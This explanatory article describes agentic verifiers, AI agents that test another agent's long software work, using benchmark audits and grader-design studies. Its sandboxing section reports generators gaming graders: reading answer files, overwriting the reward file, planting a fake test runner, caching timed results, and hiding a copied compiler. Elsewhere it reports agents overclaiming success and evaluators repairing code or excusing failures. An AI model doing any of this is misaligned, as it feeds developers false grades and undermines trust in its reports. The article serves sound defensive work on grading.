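# Agentic verifiers: using one AI agent to test and criticise another agent's long work

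## What an agentic verifier is, and why fixed graders fall short on long tasks

An agentic verifier is an AI agent that checks another AI agent's work. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that can open files, run commands and read the results before choosing its next step. The agent being checked is the generator, and what it delivers (a code repository, web page, report or spreadsheet) is the artifact. The verifier reads the specification the generator worked from, runs or inspects the artifact, often writes its own tests, and ends with a verdict, which may be a score or a decision to accept or reject.

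Developers use these verdicts to pick the best of several attempts at a task, to decide which attempts are good enough to train on, and to supply rewards during training. In software, they have long relied mostly on fixed graders, which are cheaper than agentic verifiers. A fixed grader is a check, usually a test suite, that someone writes before the attempt and applies unchanged to every attempt. Fixed graders work well when a task is short and its right answer is easy to recognise, but much less well on long-horizon tasks, which take an agent many dependent steps and often hours of running. Such tasks are no longer unusual. On FrontierSWE, a benchmark of open-ended engineering problems, agents run for 11 hours per task on average, according to *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*, an announcement from Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training agents.

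### How a grade changes a model

In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the well-scored ones become more likely. One complete attempt is a rollout. A common recipe, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each rollout against its siblings instead of against an absolute standard. The generator makes a group of rollouts on the same task, each rollout receives a reward R, and the training program computes an "advantage" for each:

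advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this arithmetic for a variant of GRPO. The training program then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A cap restrains how much one update can change these probabilities.

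Suppose a generator makes eight rollouts, and the grader gives two of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has a normalized advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training on a long run adjusts thousands of separate decisions using a single number.

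The formula does not account for grading errors. If one of the six rejected rollouts was in fact sound (a false negative), a correct grade would have given it an advantage of about +1.29. It gets −0.58 instead, and the update makes the model less likely to repeat what it did correctly. A false positive, where the grader accepts faulty work, makes the model more likely to work in the same faulty way again. When every rollout in a group gets the same grade, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Xu and colleagues filter such cases out. A test suite that no honest solution can pass therefore wastes hours of computation.

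*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports signs of this loss in practice. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, sorted programming tasks by how often one of its models solved them. A much larger share of the tasks the model never solved were badly constructed, with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions, so some of the apparent difficulty came from bad grading.

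### One bookkeeping program, three graders

Suppose a generator receives a written specification for a small firm's bookkeeping program. The program must record transactions in double entry (every amount appears once as a debit and once as a credit), import bank statements, handle invoices in several currencies, close the books at year end and print a balance sheet. Importing the same statement twice must have no further effect. The generator works for eight hours and delivers a repository of about sixty files. The balance sheet is correct on the sample data, but the program has two faults. Importing a statement again records every payment a second time, and the year-end closing loses a cent when a converted amount does not round evenly, so the books no longer balance.

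A fixed test suite could fail this program for the wrong reason or pass it despite its faults. Suppose the suite's author wrote it against a reference version that records transactions with a function called `post_entry`. The specification leaves that name open, and the generator chose `record_transaction`. The tests crash on import and the program scores zero, as would a flawless program with the same function name. If the names happen to match, the suite imports one statement, closes one year in one currency, finds the expected totals and passes the program despite both faults. The test author could hardly have targeted those faults, because the program did not exist yet. The Qwen team make the same point about projects built from a specification: the text describes functions and external interfaces but leaves the internal design open, each implementation has its own corner cases, and full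 coverage can easily take hundreds of tests.

The second grader is a language model that reads the repository once and returns a score. It doesn't depend on particular function names, and it can look for code that implements each clause of the specification. But it never runs the program. A duplicate check that compares the wrong field reads almost exactly like one that compares the right field, and a missing cent shows up only when the arithmetic runs. The Qwen team observed this weakness even in an evaluator that could run code. When it relied on reading alone, it passed incorrect code that looked plausible.

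An agentic verifier would install the program in a clean folder and read the code to find out how to call it. It would import a statement with three payments, note the total, import the statement again and see the total double. Then it would write a year of transactions in three currencies, work out the closing balances separately, close the year and find the gap of one cent. Its verdict would include commands that anyone can rerun.

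This grader makes mistakes too. It may misread the specification and test for behaviour that nobody asked for, or stop before it reaches the year-end closing. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can check the wrong claim or misinterpret a tool's output, and that its verdict may still look well supported.

### How often fixed graders are wrong

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI's two audits of the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks. The original SWE-bench (2023) draws its problems from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its solution is then graded with hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix, and it must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems,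 with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits 138 problems from that already cleaned set, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% the tests demanded particular implementation details, in 18.8% they covered functions that the problem description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

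One problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, closely resembles the bookkeeping case. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so many valid solutions fail before any test runs. In another problem, from the mathematics library sympy, the developers' original fix dealt with three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the one described and failed the tests for the other two.

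The 59.4% applies only to problems OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and overly strict tests would be more common among such problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the full 500 would be about 16%, so the true rate is at least that. The selection also reveals little about tests that are too easy to pass, because models are less likely to fail problems with such tests.

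OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, and withdrew that advice in July 2026. On its 731 public tasks the pass rate of frontier models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that went through the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then examined those 286 more deeply:

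- Investigator agents, built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, worked inside each task's repository, where they could run the tests and study failed attempts. After several independent passes a researcher made the final judgment. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Experienced engineers, five to a task, formed their own view before they consulted the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

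OpenAI's figure of roughly 30% lies between the two counts. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so neither count includes what the filter missed. The finding is also convenient for OpenAI, whose models fail some of these tasks, although anyone can check the pylint and sympy cases from the earlier audit against public code.

This second audit did catch tests that were too lenient, with coverage so low that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by the investigator agents and a researcher. No other category had a larger gap. The investigator agents were in effect agentic verifiers checking a grader, and they, or the researcher who read their summaries, were less likely than the engineers to fault a test for being too easy.

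Copying also produces false positives, because a copied fix passes the tests as well as one the model wrote itself. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) covers the same faults in training data, where they directly harm training. The company checked collections of coding tasks without using a model, keeping a task only if its tests passed with the reference fix and failed with no edit. Of the 4,703 tasks in Multi-SWE, a collection spanning seven programming languages, 2,232 remained. The grader had marked some of the discarded tasks as solved even though no code had been changed.

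That procedure cannot find false negatives. The reference fix passes its own tests by definition, so a suite that only the reference fix can pass still looks sound. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* (August 2026) describes a remedy in which a judge agent explores the codebase, looks at the failing tests and may overrule them. The company gives no figures for how often the judge overrules correctly. Such a judge could accept the honest solution to the pylint problem, but it could also wrongly excuse a real bug.

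### From model judges to agent judges

Using one model to grade another predates agentic verification. From about 2023, researchers asked language models to score or compare short written answers, because human grading was slow and older automatic metrics mostly counted matching words. This practice, called LLM-as-a-judge, worked well enough on open-ended text that developers began to use the scores in training. Its weaknesses were also clear by then. Judges favoured long answers and text that resembled their own and, more basically, could assess only the material they were given, according to the first version of a survey by You and colleagues (January 2026). Researchers then gave judges calculators, search engines and code interpreters.

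*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "agent-as-a-judge" and a benchmark, DevAI, for testing the idea. DevAI has 55 small AI-development tasks, such as training a classifier and saving its results, with 365 requirements in total. Three open-source coding systems, all running on GPT-4o, attempted every task within a 30-minute limit. Three human experts then spent 58 hours deciding which requirements each system had met, and pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the judgments. They spent another 28.5 hours debating their disagreements to reach a consensus, against which the automatic judges were measured.

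| Coding system | Agreement of a single-pass model judge with the consensus | Agreement of the agent judge | Average agreement of the individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

These figures are for judges that saw the finished files without a hand-collected record of how the system had worked. The single-pass judge's 84.2% on MetaGPT overstates its ability. MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time. On OpenHands, always answering "not met" would have scored 57%, and the single-pass judge scored 60%. The agent judge came close to the average expert on two systems and beat it on the third, even though the experts had an advantage because the consensus was based on their own first judgments.

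The gain came from finding the right files. With only the component that asks whether a requirement is met, agreement on OpenHands was 65.0%. Adding a map of the project raised it to 76.0%, adding the ability to read files raised it to 82.2%, and adding a component that locates the files relevant to each requirement raised it to 90.4%. Zhuge and colleagues left out two further components, for planning and memory, because planning was unstable and errors stored in memory led to errors in later judgments. None of the components wrote tests. The programs were a few hundred lines at most, so DevAI offers little guidance on an eight-hour bookkeeping project.

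Xu and colleagues trained a judge to use code, whereas most earlier work had only prompted judges to do so. Their model writes a short Python program, runs it and reads the output, up to three times, before it scores an answer. On seven public benchmarks, it beat judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs.

"Agent" had become a loose term as designs multiplied, and the later version of the survey by You and colleagues defines it more narrowly. An ordinary model judge computes its verdict in one step from the work x and the supplied context C: ŷ = J(x, C). An agent judge keeps a state s. At each step it picks an action a (opening a file, running a command, querying a database), receives an observation o and updates the state, and the verdict depends on the final state. To qualify, a judge must perform at least one operation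 that gathers evidence, carries out a targeted check, or reassesses a judgment using the findings or reasoning of another check, and the result must feed into what follows. Two models that criticise each other's reasoning therefore qualify even if neither runs anything, but taking the majority of overall scores from five copies of a model does not, even if the copies are assigned different roles. Agentic verifiers for long tasks are a narrower category because they must use tools to inspect the artifact.

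Being an agent does not by itself make a judge better. You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three text-only reasoning models on shared benchmarks. On RM-Bench, which asks a judge to pick the better of two answers, the judge from Xu and colleagues scored 83.7% and the best text-only model 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three text-only models. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the best text-only model led narrowly, with 67.7% against 66.7%. The judges ran on different underlying models, which makes the comparison less clear. More importantly, these benchmarks consist of pairs of finished answers, which often leave an agent little to investigate. The faults in the bookkeeping program, by contrast, are visible only to a grader that runs it.

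### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

The Qwen team argues that, for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one, and proposes three criteria for a verifier. Scalability is whether it can produce verdicts efficiently enough for training. Faithfulness is how fully its verdicts reflect what the user wanted. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay faithful across varied and adversarial inputs, including the output of a generator that is being trained to score higher.

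They claim that most existing methods satisfy only two of the three properties. Test suites are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. The suite for the bookkeeping program, for example, didn't test repeated imports. Plain language models used as judges are scalable and more faithful, but a generator can learn to exploit them as it grows stronger. Human experts are faithful and robust, but too expensive to use at the scale of a training run.

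This map is useful, but it is not a measured result, and some of its entries are too generous. The DevAI experts disagreed with one another on up to 30% of judgments before discussing them, so their individual judgments were not very robust. "Relatively robust" also overrates test suites, since the Qwen team's own models often passed tests by taking shortcuts when nobody monitored how they worked.

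The team calls its own evaluator for long tasks faithful and scalable "yet approximate", and does not claim that an agent fills the empty place on the map. It expects to keep rebuilding the evaluator as generators improve. In support, it cites Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem rules out a perfect verifier for all programs, but an agent can still test specific behaviour, for example by importing one bank statement twice and looking at the total.

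## Setting up the verifier: what it sees, what it may run and what it must not change

An agentic verifier runs code from another agent, the generator, and training may have rewarded the generator for high grades as much as for sound work. Whoever sets up the verifier must ensure that it tests exactly what the generator delivered and that the delivered program cannot influence its own grade.

### From delivered files to a test run

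The developer first freezes the artifact. The generator stops, and a program outside its control copies the files into a snapshot that nobody edits. Otherwise a verdict may apply to a version that no longer exists. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required reports in both development cases. But the frozen file differed from every version the model had run.

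Next, the verifier rebuilds the program from source in a clean container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, because a compiled program left in the generator's folder may not match the source code beside it. Rebuilding does not catch every cheat, as Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found in *Multi-step SWE* when they attacked their own graders. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 programming requests on one codebase, with two to four hours per request. One task asks for a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data format. They hid the official compiler in a compressed file, unpacked it during the build and called it from a thin wrapper, and the grader passed the result. The grader now scans every file the agent can write, including the contents of compressed files, for copies of the official code.

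Leftover files can also reveal answers. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) make training tasks by deleting working code from a project and asking an agent to write it again. They remove compiled files and caches that could reveal the deleted code, and add the tests only at grading. They also test each task in six fresh containers. The two runs without the deleted code must fail, and the four runs with the original code must pass. A similar check is useful before an agentic verifier starts work, because if a program known to work fails in the container, the container is probably at fault.

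The rebuilt program then runs under an unprivileged account that cannot open the verifier's files or reach the network. The bookkeeping program only needs to read bank statements and write to its own database.

The verifier receives the specification and starts in a new session that contains none of the generator's conversation. Zeng and colleagues explain that when an agent writes tests for its own code, the tests follow its own reading of the specification, so they confirm a misreading instead of exposing it. A verifier that sees the generator's reasoning is likely to adopt the same misreading.

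A verifier that starts with a fresh context should still have access to the whole repository. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the reviewing agent receives the changed lines and can look up the rest of the code, but the benchmark withholds the Git history and the reference findings. The rest of the code matters for one of the benchmark's vulnerabilities, in the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime, where the changed function expected one kind of table index but an unchanged caller still supplied another.

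The verifier gets a read-only snapshot of the program and a separate folder for its own tests. If it could edit the program, it might repair a fault and then approve the repaired version, a failure the next section describes.

### How Multi-step SWE protects its graders

Zeng and colleagues use fixed graders and treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. Several of their early graders failed when they tried to cheat them:

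- In a task to build tools for the Go language, a submitted program opened the file of expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. Submitted code now runs under an account that cannot read that file.
- In a file-server task, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1, and the step passed. The grader now ends the agent's processes before it computes the reward, and sends the score through a channel the agent cannot write to.
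- In a Java task, a planted copy of the test runner reported every test as passing. The grader now loads its own runner first.
- In a cryptography task that rewards speed, a function stored its results and returned them when the same inputs came again. It appeared 194 times faster than the original, against 38 times for the reference solution. The inputs now change on every timed call.

A step also scores zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than declared, or if grading exceeds its time limit. Without this rule, a program could hide its failures by crashing the test runner. The official test suites for many of the tasks are public, so an agent could store their answers. For the tasks that upgrade a program to newer versions of a standard, the graders therefore add altered copies of the tests. In the Ethereum task, for example, they change the account balances and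 computation limits, which changes the correct results.

Rebuilding, ending leftover processes and protecting the score apply unchanged to an agentic verifier, because they do not depend on how the grader reaches its verdict. An agentic verifier may start without any expected outputs to hide, but once it has worked out the closing balances for the bookkeeping program, its worksheet needs the same protection as a stored answer file. The verifier and the program under test therefore need separate user accounts. Altered public tests matter less if the verifier invents its own inputs, but if it only reruns the tests in the repository, a program that returns stored answers will pass.

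The zero-score rule needs more judgment. A verifier agent can find out why a test did not run and install a missing system package where a fixed grader would have failed the program, but it can also use that freedom to excuse a real crash. One workable rule is to count a failure to start against the program if its documented instructions don't work, and to leave a requirement unresolved if the verifier ran out of time.

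Isolation also doesn't prevent text in the work from misleading the verifier. A comment such as "duplicate imports handled and tested" has no effect on a test suite, but a language model reads it along with the code and may accept it as true.

### Whether to show the trace and the generator's own account

Besides the artifact, a rollout leaves a trace, which contains the commands, edits and messages in order, and the generator's own account of its work, which is usually its final message.

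An agent's own report of success is weak evidence that its work is complete. Zeng and colleagues had a model classify 2,157 final reports. When an agent called its step complete and named no shortcoming, the grader still failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one combination of agent and model declared success on every task, but manual checks confirmed success on 57% of them. Such claims can also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that model judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the work is complete.

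Builders' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* compared builders' reports with the records of their work. All nine reports that the records did not support claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A verifier can therefore use admitted gaps to decide where to look, and test claims of success.

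The trace is more useful, since it can show what neither the artifact nor the account contains. Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the runs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), and in most of those runs the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Zeng and colleagues found traces in which the generator had already come across the defect, which would show a verifier where to look. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of arguments in a mail command to match a test it had written, contrary to the standard in its own workspace.

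Four experiments vary what the judge can see, although none of them involves an agent that builds and tests a large program. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, into correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the correct one. A small open-weight model that saw only the request and reply could not distinguish these runs from the clean ones. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 clean runs. A verifier also needs the right question. When the model saw the same steps but was asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty runs and on their clean counterparts fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

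Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested a verifier called Sauron on personal-assistant tasks. Sauron searches the final state of the files and the trace, and retrieves only short passages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unmet requirements it finds with the share of its objections that are right, was 0.96 out of 1. Removing the trace lowered the score by 0.15, while putting the full trace in Sauron's context raised it by 0.01 and tripled the cost. The loss from removing the trace would probably be smaller on ordinary work, because the test set included artificial faults, many of which appear only in the trace.

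The other two experiments show the harm a trace can do. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) gave judges 109 generated video clips in which a requested action either happened or visibly didn't. Three open-weight models wrongly accepted 7% to 19% of the failed clips when they saw only the frames, and 78% to 90% when they also saw an execution log reporting success. Telling them to ignore everything but the frames lowered the rate only to 41% to 63%. The log had little effect on the stronger commercial models; GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 12% to 14%. Xu recommends giving the judge only the kind of evidence that can settle each requirement: frames for what the video shows, and the log for how the agent worked. This offers protection even when nobody has measured how much the judge trusts logs.

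*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares three judges that looked for harm done by agents, such as stolen files. The trace judge saw the trace, the state judge could inspect the resulting files and systems with read-only tools, and the third judge had both. Of 127 harms, the trace judge found 76 and the state judge found 99. Together they found 109. The judge with both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the state judge. On 150 computer-use episodes, it averaged 7.4 calls to gather evidence, compared with 18.5 for the state judge. It seems to have relied on the trace when it could have inspected the files and systems itself.

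Sauron benefited from having both kinds of evidence. The difference may be that it checks every claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. A stronger model alone does not solve the problem. Sanayei and colleagues gave the full trace to two other verifiers running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and both flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones in cases where the agent's claims conflicted with the actual state.

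For the bookkeeping program, this evidence favours two separate sessions. In the first, the verifier tests the program and files its findings without seeing the trace or the generator's account. In the second, it searches the trace for signs of defects and for breaches of rules about how to do the work, then tests each suspicion on the program. (A later section covers monitoring traces for shortcuts.) A failure demonstrated in the first session should stand even if the trace looks clean.

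Accepting an alarm from either judge also means accepting the false alarms of both. On 86 harmless episodes, Setia and colleagues' trace judge raised 6 false alarms and their state judge raised 14, so the two together would raise at least 14. In training, these would be false negatives, because harmless episodes would be marked as failures. Requiring a command that reproduces each reported failure should remove some of them, though Setia and colleagues did not test this.

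### Prime Intellect's solver and judge

Prime Intellect released a programming interface for this arrangement in August 2026. Its `AgenticJudgeEnv` runs two agents in sequence, a solver (the generator) and then a judge (the verifier). The solver runs on the task and returns a trace. If the run ended in an error, the sequence stops. Otherwise the program builds a new task from the trace and runs the judge on it. In the built-in version, the judge runs code to check the finished attempt, according to Prime Intellect's documentation page *Env*.

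An agent in this library combines a model, a harness (the program that gives the model its tools and working loop) and a policy for where it runs. The judge can therefore use a different model from the solver and run in a different container. The developer controls what the judge sees through the function that turns the solver's trace into the judge's task. This function could pass on the whole message history, or only the specification and the location of the frozen files. In the documentation's example of a debate between two agents, the judge receives the question and each debater's last reply.

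Prime Intellect places a server between the solver's container and the model to record each request and response, so the trace does not depend on the solver's description of events. The recorded messages are still the solver's own words, however, and can contain false claims.

Two further functions connect the sequence to training. The first can mark the judge as not trainable, so that updates change only the solver, and the second can turn the verdict into a reward on the solver's trace. None of this freezes or rebuilds the files by itself. Two agents can have separate roles and still share a folder, so a developer has to check that the judge receives a protected copy of it.

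### A report on the bookkeeping program

A verdict is easier to check if every finding can be traced to its evidence. Sauron attaches a receipt to each verdict, listing the claims behind it and where to find the evidence for each. A separate component retrieves that evidence, compares exact values mechanically, and sends interpretations to a model call that is given only the claim and the cited passage. Removing these checks lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut cost by 40%, so they are most worthwhile when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

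The report should also quote the part of the specification behind each claim. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with human graders, and in all but three the dispute was about how to read the requirement. For the bookkeeping program, the main part of a report could look like this, with invented figures:

| Claim | Check | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every amount appears once as a debit and once as a credit" (specification) | Record 200 transactions in one currency and add up both sides | Both sides total 84,210.55; commands and output in log 1 | Met |
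| "Importing the same statement twice must have no further effect" (specification) | Import three payments, then import the same file again | Total is 235.50 after the first import and 471.00 after the second; log 2 | Not met |
| "Close the books at year end" (specification), read as requiring that they still balance | Close a year of transactions in three currencies and compare with a separate calculation | Debits exceed credits by 0.01; log 3 | Not met |
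| "All tests pass" (generator's final message) | Rerun the generator's tests on the rebuilt program | 48 of 48 pass, but none imports a statement twice; log 4 | Confirmed |

The report identifies the snapshot by a checksum, a short code that changes if any file changes, and recommends rejection because of the two unmet requirements. It then lists what stayed unresolved:

- The specification does not say whether an invoice paid in a later month should use the exchange rate of the invoice date or the payment date. The program uses the invoice date.
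- The verifier had no sample of the bank's older statement format, so it did not test that import.
- A year-end closing with 100,000 transactions was still running when the verifier reached its time limit.

Developers treat such items differently. Sauron marks a requirement as unmet if its budget runs out, whereas Setia and colleagues record an abstention and report how often a judge reached any verdict. Here the program should be rejected under either rule, because two faults have already been demonstrated. If the generator fixed both, the program would still fail on the large closing under Sauron's rule, even if that closing would have finished correctly a few minutes later.

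## Testing a whole software project or web application

When a generator builds a whole program from a written specification, the verifier must first work out what to test. *The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluator for this job. The Qwen team compared five versions of the evaluator's instructions and described the mistakes that led to each revision.

### From a specification to two scores

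The evaluator first divides the specification into a checklist of N requirements that it can check one at a time. It writes and runs tests for them, and then checks that the program works from start to finish. Its report contains two scores. The checklist pass rate is the share of requirements that the program meets:

S_pass = requirements met / N

The overall score, S_eval, is the evaluator's judgment of the program as a whole, and 8 or more counts as a pass. The Qwen team added it because some requirements matter more than others, and a plain average gives them all equal weight.

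For the bookkeeping program, a short checklist could look like this:

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record each amount as one debit and one credit | Enter a sale and read both accounts | Met |
| Import a bank statement | Import three payments and count the new entries | Met |
| Importing the same statement again has no further effect | Import the file a second time | Not met |
| Handle invoices in several currencies | Issue one invoice each in euros, dollars and yen | Met |
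| Close the books at year end | Close a year in three currencies and compare debits with credits | Not met |
| Print a balance sheet | Print one from the sample data and compare it with a separate calculation | Met |

The program meets four of six requirements, so its pass rate is 0.67. Another program could have the same pass rate if it couldn't handle foreign currencies or print a balance sheet. Its user would notice both gaps on the first day, and neither would damage any records. The first program corrupts the accounts without warning, so it deserves a lower overall score.

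The pass rate also depends on how the evaluator divides the specification. If it lists the three currencies as separate requirements, the same program meets six of eight and its pass rate rises to 0.75. Pass rates for rival programs are therefore comparable only if the evaluator uses the same checklist for all of them.

Most of these tests exercise one function at a time. For the end-to-end check, the evaluator follows the program's instructions in a clean folder. It installs the program, imports a statement, issues an invoice, closes the year and then prints the balance sheet. This can expose faults that separate tests miss. For instance, if the generator named one of its files `decimal.py`, that file could hide Python's decimal module and crash the program at launch, while tests that run from another folder still pass.

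Two agents can also agree on the checklist before any code is written. Anthropic describes such a system in an engineering post on long-running coding agents. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One stage, a level editor for a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then graded each stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the stage failed if any grade fell below its minimum. This arrangement settles ambiguities early, but it also gives the generator a say in the standard it has to meet.

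### Measuring the evaluator

The Qwen team measured the evaluator's accuracy on programs whose quality it already knew. It used 104 tasks from *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild an existing Python library from an empty folder and a specification of about 18,800 tokens. Each library has its own test suite, which the agent never sees. The team collected attempts by several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, and kept up to four per task, choosing attempts with widely differing test results. It treated the share of the original tests that an attempt passed as its true score.

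Suppose four generators have each built a bookkeeping program, and an original test suite exists:

| Program | Original tests passed | Evaluator's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 7 |
| B | 70% | 8 |
| C | 40% | 3 |
| D | 20% | 3 |

The team's main measures work as follows:

- Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks on which the evaluator's favourite is also the program that passes the most tests. Here the evaluator prefers B to A, so the task counts as a miss.
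- Regret is the test score that the choice gives up, in this case 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Choosing D would also have been a miss, but with a regret of 0.60.
- Kendall's tau compares every pair of programs with different test scores. A pair counts +1 if the evaluator puts it in the same order as the tests, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if it gives both programs the same score. Tau is the average over all pairs. Here the evaluator gets four pairs right, reverses A and B, and ties C and D, so tau is (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5.

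An evaluator that chose at random among four programs would have a best-of-N accuracy of about 25% and a tau near zero.

### The mistakes behind each version

The evaluator's original instructions were to draw up a checklist, verify each item by reviewing the code, and write a report. The team ran the evaluator on Qwen-Plus, one of its own models. It often read the code without running anything, and when it wrote tests, they were too few or too simple to reveal real bugs. To address this, version v1 of the instructions required it to run tests.

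The v1 evaluator mostly tested functions separately. It gave high scores even to repositories that could not work as a whole because of an import error or conflicting dependencies. v2 added end-to-end checks.

The evaluator also strayed from its role. Sometimes it repaired the generator's code and then scored the repaired program. Sometimes it ran the tests already in the repository instead of writing its own. It also excused failed tests by arguing that the generator's different behaviour was acceptable. Version v3 was meant to stop all of this. The read-only snapshot described in the previous section prevents the repairs even if the evaluator ignores its instructions.

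Excuses are harder to rule out, because sometimes the test is wrong. Suppose the evaluator expects an error message when it imports a statement twice, but the program skips the duplicates without one. The specification requires only that the second import have no further effect, so the program is right and the evaluator should drop its test. If the second import instead doubles the total, and the evaluator reasons that a user might want to record the payments twice, the evaluator is excusing a fault. One way to tell these cases apart is to let the evaluator overrule a failed test only if it can quote a clause of the specification that permits the behaviour.

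Version v4 dealt with excessive reading. The evaluator had been reading large parts of the codebase when it needed only the entry points and interface descriptions, and the extra code distracted it. Version v5 added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules, and most of the results got worse.

Anthropic reports similar trouble with an evaluator that operated web applications through a browser. In early runs it found real problems, but then judged them minor and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially and miss edge cases. An engineer read its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and revised the prompt over several rounds, but the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. This is one engineer's account and includes no error rates, but it describes the same kinds of mistakes in another company's model.

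### What the figures support

*The Verification Horizon* reports these results for the five versions. The last two columns show Pearson correlations with the original tests, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

| Version | Main change | Best-of-N accuracy | Average regret | Kendall's tau | Correlation of overall score | Correlation of pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
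| v1 | Run tests | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| v2 | Check end to end | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.623 |
| v3 | Keep to the evaluator's role | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 | 0.556 | 0.599 |
| v4 | Read selectively | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 | 0.598 | 0.562 |
| v5 | Add many detailed rules | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 | 0.541 | 0.516 |

The evaluator got better at ranking programs. Its tau rose from 0.379 to 0.473, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 74 of every 100 pairs in the right order, up from about 69. The team chose v4 for its later experiments.

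Regret, however, did not improve: it was 0.086 under v1 and 0.089 under v4, although v4 chose the best program more often. Each miss must therefore have caused a larger average loss. Dividing the average regret by the share of misses gives a loss of about 0.20 per miss under v1 and 0.27 under v4. A developer who only wants to keep one good program out of four would have gained almost nothing from the three rounds of revision.

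The team also says that the overall score correlates with the tests consistently better than the pass rate does, but in its own table this is true only from v4 on. Under v1, v2 and v3 the pass rate correlates better. Its correlation under v2 is the highest in the table, slightly above that of the overall score under v4, the combination the team adopted. The claim does hold for the final instructions, since the overall score correlated better with all four models on which the team later ran v4.

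Another claim is that v4 is the best version for filtering, meaning that the programs it scores highly are better on average than those the other versions score highly. Programs that v4 scores at 8 or above do have the highest average, passing 62.5% of the original tests. At a threshold of 9, v4 comes fourth out of five, with 62.4% against 72.5% for v1. Most of the figures at that threshold are based on only 22 to 30 programs per version, so they may reflect little more than chance.

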